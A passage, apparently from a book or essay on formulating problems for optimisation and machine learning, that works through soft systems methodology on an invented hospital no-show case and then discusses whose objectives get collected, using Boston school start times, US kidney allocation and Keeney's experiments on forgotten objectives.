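The last row of the table matters most to a developer. The first definition treats patients' attendance as fixed, like the opening hours, so the hospital can adjust only the booking. The second treats attendance as something the hospital can change, and a developer can't tell from the original request which definition is right.

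### Activity models and their measures

The group builds an **activity model** from each root definition. This is a diagram of about seven activities that the definition logically requires, with arrows showing which depend on which. Checkland thinks twenty minutes should be enough to build one. For the second definition, the activities might be to list who needs to be seen and by when, find out what keeps patients away, predict who is likely to miss an appointment, offer suitable help, book the appointment, hold the consultation, and contact anyone who still did not come. An arrow runs from the second activity to the fourth because staff cannot offer suitable help until they know what keeps patients away. The model for filling slots does not need an activity for finding this out.

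The hard part is to model the definition rather than the current arrangements. One distribution manager kept drawing how his department already worked, which would have left the group comparing the department with itself.

Every model also includes monitoring, which needs at least three criteria. **Efficacy** is whether the transformation happens, **efficiency** is whether it uses as few resources as possible, and **effectiveness** is whether it serves the longer-term aim, R. A headache pill is efficacious if it relieves the headache. It is inefficient if it costs too much, and it may be ineffective if the headache was a sign of a serious illness that the patient now ignores. Users can add other criteria, such as whether the activity is ethical.

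At the hospital, the efficacy of the first system is the share of slots in which a doctor sees a patient. Its efficiency depends on how much waiting and overtime it takes to fill them, and its effectiveness depends on whether fuller clinics make better use of staff. For the second system, efficacy is the share of patients seen by the date they need to be, efficiency is the cost of each extra patient seen, and effectiveness is whether patients' health improves as a result.

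### How each definition becomes a different plan

A developer can turn the two efficacy criteria into objectives. The first is to maximise the expected number of slots used, minus a penalty each time two patients arrive for the same slot. The second is to minimise the expected number of patients the hospital doesn't see in time.

For example, a hospital clinic might have two slots, each booked for a patient who needs to be seen this week and has a 50 per cent chance of attending. The hospital could leave the bookings alone. It could add to each slot a second patient who is 90 per cent likely to attend but could safely wait until next week. Or it could offer the two original patients transport or a better time, which is assumed to raise each patient's chance of attending to 80 per cent. The clinic sees everyone who attends.

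| Plan | Expected slots used | Expected clashes | Original patients expected to go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bookings alone | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Double-book both slots | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Offer transport or a new time | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

A double-booked slot stays empty only if both patients miss it, with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so two such slots give an expected 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 used slots. Both patients arrive with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which gives an expected 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 clashes. Under the first objective, double-booking is the best option as long as the penalty for a clash is less than a third of the value of a used slot, since 1.9 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 1.6. Under the second objective, double-booking is no better than doing nothing, and the offer of help is the best option.

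The first objective also determines whom to double-book. Adding the second patient to the slot of someone with a 50 per cent chance of coming fills the slot an extra 45 times in a hundred and causes 45 clashes. Adding the same patient to the slot of someone who is 90 per cent likely to come fills it only 9 more times and causes 81 clashes. An optimiser will therefore double-book the patients who are predicted to miss their appointments, even if nobody specified that it should.

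A root definition does not by itself determine which measure to use. A developer with the second definition in mind might still maximise the total number of patients seen, which sounds like care. Double-booking would again score higher, at 2.8 patients to 1.6, because under that measure one patient can substitute for another. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023), a case study of building such a tool, points out that overbooking lets other patients use the time but does nothing for the patient who missed needed care.

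Both plans can use the same prediction model. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a commercial model in use in New York that scores each patient's risk of missing an appointment, first when staff book it and then every night in the week before. Staff may respond to a high score by overbooking the slot or by contacting the patient. A more accurate model would make either response more precise, but it would not help anyone choose between them.

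Most published research starts from the first definition. According to the review *Data in ambulatory care logistics*, most work on appointment scheduling minimises overtime, idle time and patients' waiting time. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to double-booking. A developer who looked up how others had tackled missed appointments would therefore find the "fill slots" formulation ready-made.

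### What overbooking does to waiting times

The way a scheduling problem is formulated has measurably affected who waits. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) studied a large US specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments. Standard scheduling systems predict each patient's chance of attending, then look for the schedule that minimises a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the provider's idle time and overtime. On the clinic's data, such a system made Black patients wait about 30 per cent longer than others.

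Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, explain how this happens even when the predictions are accurate. The cheapest schedule puts the patients least likely to attend into a double-booked slot or the slot straight after one. If both patients arrive for a 30-minute slot, one of them waits half an hour, and the delay carries over to the next patient. In the United States, Black patients have on average been more likely to miss appointments, for reasons that include low income, so they get most of the bad slots. Shanklin and colleagues compare four changes to the standard system:

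| Change | Extra waiting time for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Make no individual predictions | None | 14% |
| Predict without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |

Rewriting the objective worked better than degrading the predictions, and the best rewrite removed the gap with almost no loss of efficiency. These results come from schedules computed on simulated and real data, not from a trial in a working clinic. All four changes also stay within the first root definition. They share the waiting more fairly among patients who come, but they are not designed to help a patient who has no way of getting there. A team could therefore fix the bias in its objective and still have solved a problem that the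 patients would not have chosen.

### Comparing the models with the real hospital

The group now uses its models to question the real situation. For each activity in a model, people ask whether it happens, who does it, how and when, and who else could do it. They usually use a chart with activities down the side and questions along the top, though Checkland and Poulter warn against plodding through every cell. The group can also talk with the models pinned to the wall, or write a story of how things would go according to a model and compare it with what happened last time. A chemical company compared a story with past events in this way for the start-up of new plants, because it had always treated each plant as if it were its first.

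At the invented hospital, the chart shows that nobody finds out why patients stay away. Schedulers record that a patient did not attend and move on. When someone rings a sample of these patients, many say they booked months earlier and have since forgotten the appointment or recovered. This would fit the wider evidence, since *Data in ambulatory care logistics* cites a review in which the main predictors of a missed appointment were a long delay after booking and a history of missing appointments. Neither root definition mentioned the delay, but working through the models led the group to notice it, so they write a third definition, for a system that sees patients soon after their referral.

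Groups find the questions about measures hardest. Few organisations can say how they would know whether an activity was effective, so a developer who needs an objective should expect the group to take a long time to answer.

### Accommodation instead of consensus

The purpose of the debate is to find an **accommodation**, a version of the situation that people with different views can all live with. Checkland and Poulter think consensus, where everyone holds the same view, is rare on anything people care about. During Britain's coal strikes of the 1970s, the two sides disagreed about pay, but neither was willing to destroy the industry. Members of the miners' union still went down every pit each day to keep the pumps running, because a flooded mine is lost for good.

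A change must be desirable in light of the debate that the models provoked, and culturally feasible, meaning possible for these particular people with their history and politics. Checkland and Poulter advise proposing a specific change and seeing how people react, because this is easier than discussing accommodation in the abstract.

The hospital first considers combining the two plans by offering help to both patients and also double-booking their slots. But patients who have had help mostly turn up, so the expected number of clashes would rise from 0.9 to 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44, and the doctors refuse. The group instead agrees that staff will offer transport or a new time to every patient the model flags, ask for confirmation two days ahead, and double-book only the slots of patients who do not reply, with at most one such slot per session. The operations director still cares most about empty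 slots and the medical director about untreated patients, but both can defend the plan to their own staff.

The developer's task is now to minimise the number of patients seen too late, subject to a minimum level of slot use and a limit on clashes. The plan still includes the prediction model, but it also needs someone to pay for transport and someone to make the phone calls, neither of which was in the original request.

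### Two related methods

*Operational Research*, an encyclopaedic survey of the field by Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023), lists soft systems methodology as one of three core problem structuring methods. The other two are Strategic Options Development and Analysis (SODA), which Colin Eden developed from cognitive mapping, and the strategic choice approach, which came out of planning.

In SODA, a facilitator interviews people separately and draws each person's reasoning as a map of statements joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one thing may lead to another. The group then works on a merged map. At the hospital, one chain might run from "clinics overrun" through "patients wait for hours" to "patients stop coming", which would warn the group that double-booking could cause the problem it is meant to solve. SODA stays close to what individuals believe, whereas SSM builds deliberately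 artificial models that nobody need believe. (Such maps can also be a source of objectives.)

The strategic choice approach suits a group that broadly agrees on its purpose but faces several connected decisions under uncertainty. The group works out which options are compatible, identifies what it is unsure about, and separates what it must decide now from what it can leave for later. The hospital might decide on confirmation calls now and put off the transport contract until it knows how many patients need transport.

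As a rough rule based on these differences, SSM fits best when people disagree about what an activity is for, SODA when they disagree about what causes what, and strategic choice when the decisions depend on each other. Practitioners often mix the methods, and no controlled evidence supports this rule or any other way of choosing among them.

### How well people have tested these methods

There is plenty of evidence for SSM, but it is weak. *Using SSM in Project Management* (Sarnoe, Paucar-Caceres and colleagues, 2019) refers to several hundred documented uses of SSM and to surveys of how widely it is used. These surveys show that practitioners find SSM worth their time, but they cannot show that it improved their decisions.

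Sarnoe and colleagues' own study is typical of the case evidence. A change-management team at a university in the north of England had run about a hundred projects, and outcomes tended to drift from the original objectives even when a project succeeded. The researchers applied SSM's analyses to five completed projects and concluded that the method helps to expose such drift and encourages negotiation. They could explain the drift, but because the projects were already finished, they could not test whether SSM would have prevented it.

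Midgley, Cavana and colleagues (2013), in *Towards a new framework for evaluating systemic problem structuring methods*, found that supporters often make significant claims for these methods, usually based on single case studies. Very few evaluations compare methods or practitioners. *Towards a New Framework for Evaluating Systemic and Participative Methods*, an earlier paper by Midgley, Foote and colleagues, reports that the evidence is usually the practitioner's own reflections, and less often a questionnaire for participants. Those reflections are weak evidence, because a practitioner who has just spent months on a project is poorly placed to judge whether it was worthwhile.

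It is also hard to tell which cases count as uses of SSM. Some published studies claim to have used the method without following it, so Checkland and his colleague Jim Scholes set out rules for a valid claim. One is that the user must not assume that the real world consists of systems. Yearworth and White note in *The Non-Codified Use of Problem Structuring Methods* that engineers also often structure problems in similar ways without naming what they do. Any count of successes therefore includes some projects that did not use the method and leaves out others that in effect did.

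Controlled comparison is rare because each situation happens only once, and the facilitator's skill and the local context affect the result. The people involved may also be pursuing different ends, so it is unclear what would count as success. Midgley and colleagues proposed a framework meant to serve both local evaluation and longer-term comparison. *Evaluating problem-structuring methods* (2006) treats the methods as complex interventions that aim at change on several levels, from the individual to the whole system, which makes it even harder to trace an outcome to a cause.

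Checkland argued in 1972 that nobody could ever prove such a methodology useful, and he called its value "undecidable". If a user says that it worked, an improvised approach might still have done better, and if a user says that it failed, they might have used it badly.

Checkland's argument holds for a single project but proves less than he wanted. Doctors also cannot know what would have happened to one patient without a drug, so they compare groups. Researchers could give fifty teams the same messy brief, randomly assign half to SSM and half to an ordinary planning meeting of the same length, and count how many in each group discover a fact planted in the background material, such as the months-long delay before appointments. This would test only one of the method's purposes, and students in a classroom have no careers at stake. But the experiment would be inexpensive, and it would give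 better evidence on whether SSM prevents Type III errors than another hundred favourable case studies.

### Three objections

Critics have called SSM "managerialist" because it seems to take existing power for granted. A debate works only if people can speak freely, and a junior scheduler may not want to contradict the director who commissioned the study. The test of cultural feasibility can make this worse by ruling out whatever powerful people dislike. In the hospital example, the debate would probably also leave out patients who cannot get to appointments, since they would have the same trouble getting to a workshop.

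Checkland's reply is that a methodology is a set of principles, and that only a particular use of it can be managerialist, or radical for that matter. He can also point to Analysis Three, which puts power on the agenda. But the first reply has a price, because if the failures belong to the users, so do the successes. And identifying who has power does not reduce it. Checkland himself notes that in many settings people lack the confidence to discuss power openly. A user of SSM can partly make up for this by interviewing absent groups separately and giving their root definition the same space on the wall as the client's. (Other methods ask directly whom a study has left out.)

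Another objection is that the result depends on the facilitator, who draws the picture, lists the owners and chooses which definitions to model. Checkland and Poulter accept that competent practitioners may build different models from the same root definition, and they ask only that a model be "defensible". In their view, a user should state the framework in advance and keep a record, so that an outsider can trace how the conclusions were reached. They call this recoverability and admit that it is weaker than the repeatability of a laboratory result. A reader can see which points of view the facilitator included, but not which ones the facilitator never thought of. A second facilitator working independently on the same situation would be a better safeguard, at roughly double the cost.

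For a developer, the most practical complaint about SSM is that it does not produce anything a machine can optimise. Checkland and Poulter would agree, since they say that nobody could reduce the process to steps for "an intelligently programmed robot". A language model can now draft a rich picture or a dozen root definitions in seconds, which may well help a group that has run out of ideas, but the doctors who will have to work late must still agree to the plan themselves.

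The complaint describes SSM accurately but is much less fair as a criticism. SSM produces a better brief, which states the competing purposes and lists measures to choose from, and other methods can then work from that brief. Petropoulos and colleagues cite work that combines problem structuring with simulation and with decision analysis. Going straight to the optimiser also involves choosing a purpose, and at the hospital that would have meant favouring full clinics by default.

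### Whether there is a right problem to find

Kimball's definition of a Type III error assumes that there is a right problem, which the analyst missed. Checkland thinks a problem is a way in which someone sees part of the world, not something that exists "out there" like a beech tree. A situation that one person sees as a crisis may therefore seem normal to another. If he is right, it seems that nobody can solve the wrong problem, only one that other people would not have chosen.

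The two views conflict less than they appear to, because a formulation can go wrong in two ways. Kimball's engineer knew what he wanted but misdescribed his data, and he would have been just as wrong if everyone in the laboratory had agreed with him. The same could happen in an SSM workshop. If the whole group at the hospital decides that patients miss appointments out of carelessness, but the records show that most of those patients had booked months ahead, the group's agreement does not make it the right problem.

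But no record can show whether the hospital ought to care more about full clinics or about untreated patients. The earlier algebra measured formulation loss with a single V, a plan's true value to the people concerned. When people disagree about the purpose, there is more than one V. Measured by used slots alone, double-booking is the best of the three plans and its formulation loss is zero. Measured by how many of the two patients who needed to be seen this week go unseen, the same plan leaves 1.0 when another would have left 0.4, a loss of 0.6. Both figures are correct, but they are in different units, so adding them would require a judgement about how much an empty slot matters compared with an untreated patient. People negotiate that judgement when they look for an accommodation. They can make it badly, for example by leaving the patients out, but an analyst cannot discover it in the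 data.

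## Collecting objectives: whom to ask and what people leave out

The invented hospital group could have agreed on a plan that suited everyone in the room and still have failed the patients who could not get there. A developer can miss an objective because nobody asked the person who holds it, or because that person was asked but forgot it, as people forget much of what they want. Fixing one problem does not fix the other, so a developer has to both invite more people and ask better questions.

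### Asking who is missing

Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist, developed critical systems heuristics (CSH) in the 1980s to expose the decisions that planners make, often without noticing, about who and what to take into account. He calls these decisions boundary judgements. Planners can't avoid them because nobody can consider everything, so a plan covers only part of a situation and usually serves some people better than others.

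*Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (Ulrich, 2022) sets out twelve questions in four groups. The table puts them in plainer words and applies them to a school district choosing when its schools should start.

| Group | Question | For a school timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 1. Whose interests does the plan serve? | Teenagers, taxpayers or working parents? |
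| | 2. What is its purpose? | More sleep, cheaper buses or a fairer spread of start times? |
| | 3. What measure counts as success? | The share of high schools that start after 8 a.m.? |
| Power | 4. Who can change that measure? | The school board, or whoever writes the program? |
| | 5. What does the decision maker control? | Start times and bus routes |
| | 6. What lies outside the decision maker's control? | Parents' working hours |
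| Knowledge | 7. Who counts as an expert? | Sleep researchers, bus drivers, parents? |
| | 8. What knowledge counts? | Travel times, or also how families manage their mornings? |
| | 9. What is supposed to guarantee success? | A proof of optimality, a survey or a trial year? |
| Legitimacy | 10. Who speaks for people the plan affects but does not involve? | Somebody for parents who work in the evenings? |
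| | 11. How can those people challenge the plan? | A hearing before the vote? |
| | 12. Whose idea of improvement prevails, and what happens to the others? | Does better sleep outweigh family routine? |

A user of critical systems heuristics (CSH) asks each question twice, once about what is the case and once about what ought to be. Ulrich finds that the two answers usually differ, and each difference points to an unsettled boundary. In *Critical Systems Heuristics*, Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) suggest starting with "ought", because many people find it easier to talk about their hopes first and because their criticism of the present then rests on a standard they have stated. Root definitions in soft systems methodology also name customers and an owner, but CSH adds the question of who ought to have those roles.

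Martin Reynolds used the questions in the 1990s to evaluate three projects in Botswana, where the government and foreign donors wanted rural people to help plan the use of land and other natural resources. He thought the projects ought to benefit the rural poor, future generations and nature, and ought to be judged by whether they reduced poverty and improved the condition of the land. The immediate beneficiaries of one pilot project were local government officers, who learned to run participatory meetings. The project measured its success mainly by how many people took part and how many self-help schemes they started. Meanwhile, the government was fencing and privatising communal land, a policy that evidence since the mid-1970s had linked to rural poverty. The project could do well by its own measure while poor people lost access to the land they lived on.

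Reynolds wrote the "ought" answers himself before his fieldwork, mostly from background reading, and someone else could have written different ones. Ulrich accepts this and says that no method can determine the right boundaries. He thinks CSH can make people's assumptions visible, but that a legitimate political process must then choose among them. The evaluation also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether twelve questions uncover more than asking "who else does this affect?"

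People can also struggle with the wording of the questions. A master's student who had interviewed people about the questions commented under Ulrich's article that they liked the idea but found the questions wordy and inaccessible. Ulrich disagreed, saying that most people manage with the short versions. td-net's *Emancipatory boundary critique*, a guide for researchers, recommends preparing concrete questions for each case. In an example it borrows from Ulrich, someone hears about a new farming method and asks whether the plan will serve only people with the means and skills to adopt it.

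### Boston's school start times

In 2017, Boston Public Schools set out to change its schools' start times. Many high schools began before 8 a.m., although teenagers naturally fall asleep and wake late. American districts often stagger start times so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning, so changing one school's start time can raise the cost of busing students to others.

The district worked with Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had won its competition to improve bus routing. Their routing algorithm cut the bus fleet by 7 per cent in the summer of 2017, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. The team then searched for start times that would keep transport costs down, let high schools start later and let elementary schools finish earlier, so that young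 children would not go home in the dark.

The resulting plan was excellent by those measures. The share of high school students starting at 8 a.m. or later would have risen from about a quarter to 94 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. would have fallen from a third to about 15 per cent. In December 2017 the school committee approved the first change in start times in 30 years. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) reports that the change would have involved 85 per cent of schools.

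*Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) describes a school district's plan that infuriated parents. Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30, and families with children of different ages would have had to juggle as many as three bus schedules. Some parents expected to pay more for after-school care, and others feared that their teenagers would finish school too late for jobs and activities. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and parents protested at a committee meeting. The district withdrew the plan before the end of the month but kept the bus routes.

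Not all of these complaints show that the objective was wrong. Letting teenagers sleep meant early starts for some young children, and a parent can dislike that trade even if officials made it knowingly. The upheaval for individual families is stronger evidence of a wrong objective, because a timetable can do very well on sleep, early finishes and bus costs while giving three siblings three different morning schedules. Whatever weight the planners gave to stability, it was too small to prevent a shift of two and a quarter hours.

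The protesters did not speak for everyone either. David Scharfenberg's report for The Boston Globe, *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018), calls the dispute a fundamentally human conflict that no amount of computing power could solve. Scharfenberg also found that the preferred start times were more common in whiter and better-off areas, so some opponents were defending an advantage. A petition counts the people who object and leaves out those who would have gained, so question 10 in the table matters even when a meeting is full.

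The title of a Boston Globe opinion piece, *Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017), is fair, because a better solver would have met the same protests. Two of the researchers, Delarue and Martin, later worked with Zhen Lian on start times in San Francisco, and the three also argued that earlier attempts elsewhere had failed over policy despite excellent optimisation. They built a tool fast enough for officials to explore many schedules and see what each would cost. San Francisco changed the start times of all 133 of its schools in 2021 and saved more than 5 million dollars a year on transport. The two cities differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of involving officials earlier, but it does show that the technical problem was not what stopped Boston.

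### How public comment changed kidney allocation

US transplant officials also proposed an objective that many people disliked, but they consulted the public before using it. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the national rules, used to offer kidneys from dead donors largely to whoever had waited longest. As a result, some kidneys that would soon wear out went to young patients, and some old patients received kidneys that would outlast them.

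In 2007 the network presented a proposal based on "life years from transplant", or LYFT. LYFT is the difference between how long a patient can expect to live with a particular kidney and without it, counting each year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year with a working kidney. Suppose a 35-year-old could expect to live 20 years with the kidney or 10 on dialysis, and a 65-year-old could expect 9 years with it or 4 on dialysis. The younger patient would gain 20 − 0.8 × 10 = 12 years, and the older one 9 − 0.8 × 4 = 5.8. A rule that used LYFT alone would give the kidney to the younger patient, however long the older one had waited.

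David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) recounts the debate that followed. Critics objected that the score would move kidneys from older patients to younger ones, that its predictions were too rough for choosing between individuals, and that few patients could understand it. The network then considered matching most kidneys to patients of a similar age, but dropped the idea after federal civil rights officials raised concerns about age discrimination. The rule that took effect in December 2014 gives expected survival a much smaller role. The best fifth of kidneys go first to the fifth of patients whom the network expects to live longest after a transplant. For the other kidneys, waiting time still matters most, and it now runs from the start of dialysis even if a doctor was slow to list the patient.

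The network's simulations predicted that the new rule would add 8,380 years of life from each year's transplants. Early results moved in the intended direction. Massie and colleagues (2016), in *Early Changes in Kidney Distribution under the New Allocation System*, found that the share of recipients more than 30 years older than their donor fell from 19.4 to 15.0 per cent. The rule also gave priority to patients whose immune systems would reject almost any donor's kidney, and their share of transplants rose from 2.4 to 13.4 per cent in the first year. But the share of kidneys that were slow to start working also rose, from 25 to about 30 per cent.

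Even this long consultation missed a problem with the formula doctors used to estimate kidney function. The formula adjusted for race and made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, so many of these patients qualified for the waiting list later than they should have. The network banned the adjustment for this purpose in 2022 and then began correcting the records. By early 2024, more than 14,000 Black patients had gained waiting time, about two years on average.

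People often complain that participation is a formality. These cases suggest checking, before a consultation starts, what comments could still change. In Botswana, villagers could attend meetings but could not use them to change the policy on fencing. Boston's parents had the most influence after the vote, when they could only stop the plan. People who commented on kidney allocation changed the measure itself. But that process took about ten years, and if the network's estimate is right, each year of delay meant about 8,380 years of life lost. A consultation that can change the objective therefore also needs a deadline.

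### What people forget when somebody does ask

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst at Duke University, has long argued that people should work out what they want before they compare options. To test whether people can do this, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, ran three studies of decisions that mattered to the participants. Each participant first tried to list every objective relevant to the decision. They then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and marked which of these matched something they had already written. The remaining ticked items were objectives that mattered to the participant but that they had failed to list.

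| Decision | People analysed | Objectives ticked | Listed unaided | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 (56%) |
| Choosing a business school (executives studying at weekends) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 (54%) |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 (53%) |

People missed important objectives as well as trivial ones. In the first study, 71 per cent left out at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and 10 per cent left out the most important one. The executives ranked their objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of them, 79 per cent had left out one of their top five and 35 per cent had left out the top one.

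The internship students had a week to think, so lack of time does not explain the result. They were also in the middle of choosing an internship, received a reminder and could consult other people. They later rated the objectives they had missed as nearly as important as those they had listed (6.8 against 7.4 out of 9).

Keeney found similar omissions at Seagate Software, a new company formed from about a dozen acquisitions. In 1995 he interviewed twelve of its executives for about an hour each, prompting them with questions about customers, shareholders and their own ambitions, and then sent them their lists of objectives to correct. The combined list had 39 objectives, and the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36 per cent. The most thorough had named 23 and the least thorough 8.

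These figures may overstate the problem. People might tick a reasonable-sounding item on a printed list even if they would never have missed it. The internship study did include a bogus objective, which people rated at only 2.9, but the researchers added it at the rating stage, so they did not find out how many people would have ticked it on the master list. At Seagate, agreeing that a list describes the company is also a weaker test than asking each executive to confirm every item. On the other hand, participants matched their own notes to the master list generously, which made their original lists look more complete than they were. One student counted "an enjoyable environment" as a match for making good networking contacts.

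Bond and colleagues did not test whether forgotten objectives lead to worse decisions. They probably do sometimes, because a person who has forgotten an objective has no reason to look for information about it. The results still give developers enough reason not to treat one person's first list as complete.

### Which prompts help

In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) first asked students why they had missed so many objectives when choosing a poster for their room. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49 per cent described thinking too narrowly and 36 per cent not thinking hard enough. Three experiments then tested remedies.

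The first involved 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic. They listed 7.25 objectives on average, then saw headings such as "personal objectives after graduating" and added 4.5 more. Some of the additions overlapped with earlier ones, so the students recovered only about 3 of the 12 objectives they had missed. Having a second chance to think could explain the gain as well as the headings could.

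The next experiment therefore gave the help at the start. Among 158 business students, those who saw headings listed 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those who saw a blank page, but both groups missed 7.9 objectives from the master list. The headings made the lists more specific but no more complete. Students who first saw four sample objectives missed the most, 10.8. Memory researchers have found a similar effect, in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. A form that offers a few examples may therefore cause people to leave out more objectives.

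The last experiment tested encouragement. After 295 business students had listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship, the researchers asked them to try again in one of six ways. One was a simple review. In the other five, the researchers first told students that people typically list less than half of their important objectives at the first attempt, and that most can add more.

| Request | Average number added | Share who added any |
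|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Most people miss half: add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Most people miss half: add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Most people miss half: add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Most people miss half: add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Most people miss half: add any more, under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Asking "Have you missed anything?" is probably the most common way to check a list of requirements, but it hardly worked. Telling people that they had probably missed half produced five times as many additions. Higher targets also produced more objectives. Students rated the objectives they added about as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28). These results count what people added, so they don't show how much of each student's full set was still missing.

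Bond and colleagues recommend that each person first list objectives alone and then try to double the length of the list. People should see a template or talk as a group only after that, because hearing other people's ideas can draw them away from their own. The group's list should combine all the individual ones. An analyst could follow this procedure in an afternoon without special knowledge of the decision.

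### From means to ends

Keeney's value-focused thinking separates two kinds of objectives that a long list mixes together. A **fundamental objective** is an end in itself for the decision at hand, and a **means objective** matters because it helps to achieve something else. The same words can describe either kind. "Learn more" is a means objective for a student who wants to earn more, and a fundamental objective for one who simply enjoys knowing things.

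An analyst can tell means from fundamental objectives by asking "why does that matter?" and repeating the question for each answer. A school official who wants high schools to start after 8 a.m. might answer that teenagers would sleep longer, and then that longer sleep would make them healthier and help them learn more. If the official then says that students' health and learning simply matter, those are fundamental objectives. Asking "how else could we achieve that?" about each answer produces new options, such as shorter bus journeys or less homework, which a developer who had encoded the start time as the objective would not have considered.

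Fundamental objectives are for judging options. If means objectives go into the score as well, some effects count twice. Suppose a district cares equally about students' sleep and the cost of childcare, and scores two timetables out of 10 on each, with cheaper childcare scoring higher. If it then adds "late start" as a third objective, although it only wants late starts because they help students sleep, it counts sleep twice.

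| Timetable | Sleep | Childcare | Late start | Average of sleep and childcare | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 9 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Timetable B is better on what the district cares about, but A ranks higher once the extra column is included. An optimiser would therefore choose A even if it calculated everything correctly.

The chain works only if it starts from something people care about, and official goals may be a poor starting point. Drawing on work with more than 250 organisations, Eden and Ackermann (2013) argue in *Problem structuring* that published goals often have little to do with what managers do. They recommend starting with the issues that managers spend time on. Managers usually name these readily, and an issue is a problem only because it threatens something they want.

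This also brings out what Eden and Ackermann call negative goals, the outcomes people want to avoid. A publisher's marketing department would not list "no burnout" among its marketing goals, but once its staff have too much to do, any plan must prevent burnout. Such goals matter a great deal in an encoded objective, because a machine may cause a disaster that nobody told it to avoid. The evidence is the two consultants' own experience, which fits with the experiments on forgetting but does not measure how many negative goals people leave out.

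### Drawing the problem with the people who live with it

Lists also do not show how one thing affects another. In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020), Donald Martin and colleagues at Google proposed that machine learning developers address this with community-based system dynamics. People who live with a problem and the developers together draw diagrams of its causes, with arrows showing what raises or lowers what, and look for feedback loops.

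Predictive policing shows why it matters to ask about feedback loops. When a model trained on past arrest records rates one neighbourhood as high-risk, police send more officers there. The officers make more arrests, the new records raise the neighbourhood's rating, and police send still more officers. Someone who lives there might well point this out at the first meeting, while a developer who has only the arrest records could take the rising numbers as proof that the model was right.

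The diagrams take training to read, and much of the software is proprietary. *SYMBIOSIS* (Sethi, Martin and Klu, 2025) describes a platform meant to remove these obstacles. It collects published system dynamics models, sorts them by topic, and uses Google's Gemini model to translate diagrams into plain language and descriptions into diagrams. A developer could look up how others have explained a social problem before choosing what to predict.

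We don't know whether the platform leads to better formulations. Sethi and colleagues report that it assigns papers to the United Nations' development goals with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.67, but they don't compare problems that developers formulated with and without it. A searchable library also creates a risk that developers will skip the meetings in the 2020 proposal, which included people they usually leave out. A published diagram of another city's problem may suggest good questions, but the people at a meeting can also object when developers get the current problem wrong.

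### Interviews by language models

Language models make it cheap to interview thousands of people one at a time. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a model question people for about five minutes on matters such as which articles they would like to read, or when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The participants then judged new cases, and the researchers tested how well a model could predict those judgements from the interview. The interviews were often more informative than instructions that people wrote for themselves. Participants also said that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of, which is what the experiments on forgotten objectives would lead one to expect. (An AI system can also put such questions to its user in the middle of a task.)

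Such an interviewer could easily use the prompts that worked for Bond and colleagues. It could ask for an unaided list, say that most people miss half of their objectives, request a specific number of additions, and ask why each one matters. It could also do widespread harm by offering everyone the same few examples. It reaches only people who are invited and willing to talk to a machine, so it does little for anyone the developer never thought to include.

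### Whether asking creates the answer

Some psychologists argue that people often have no settled preference until somebody asks, and then build one out of whatever the question brings to mind. The Boston case is some evidence for this. Before the algorithm, few parents had thought about teenagers' sleep and school start times together, and even fewer realised that starting high schools later would mean starting elementary schools earlier. There was probably little public preference to collect on that trade-off. The number of objectives students produced also depended on how many the researchers requested.

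People mostly valued the objectives that came from a prompt nearly as much as the ones they had listed themselves. The executives in the 2008 study ranked their ten most important objectives about a week after seeing the master list. The objectives they had left off their own lists had an average rank of 5.8, close to the 5.1 of those they had listed. If asking only created objectives, the prompted ones should have ranked lower. A week is a short time, but the result suggests that the master list reminded people of real concerns more than it gave them new ones.

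A developer can run a similar check by asking again later without the prompts, or by having two interviewers use different wording and comparing the results. Objectives that appear both times deserve more trust. Preferences that change with the wording suggest that people need more information about the consequences before the developer encodes what they said.

### What a longer list leaves unsettled

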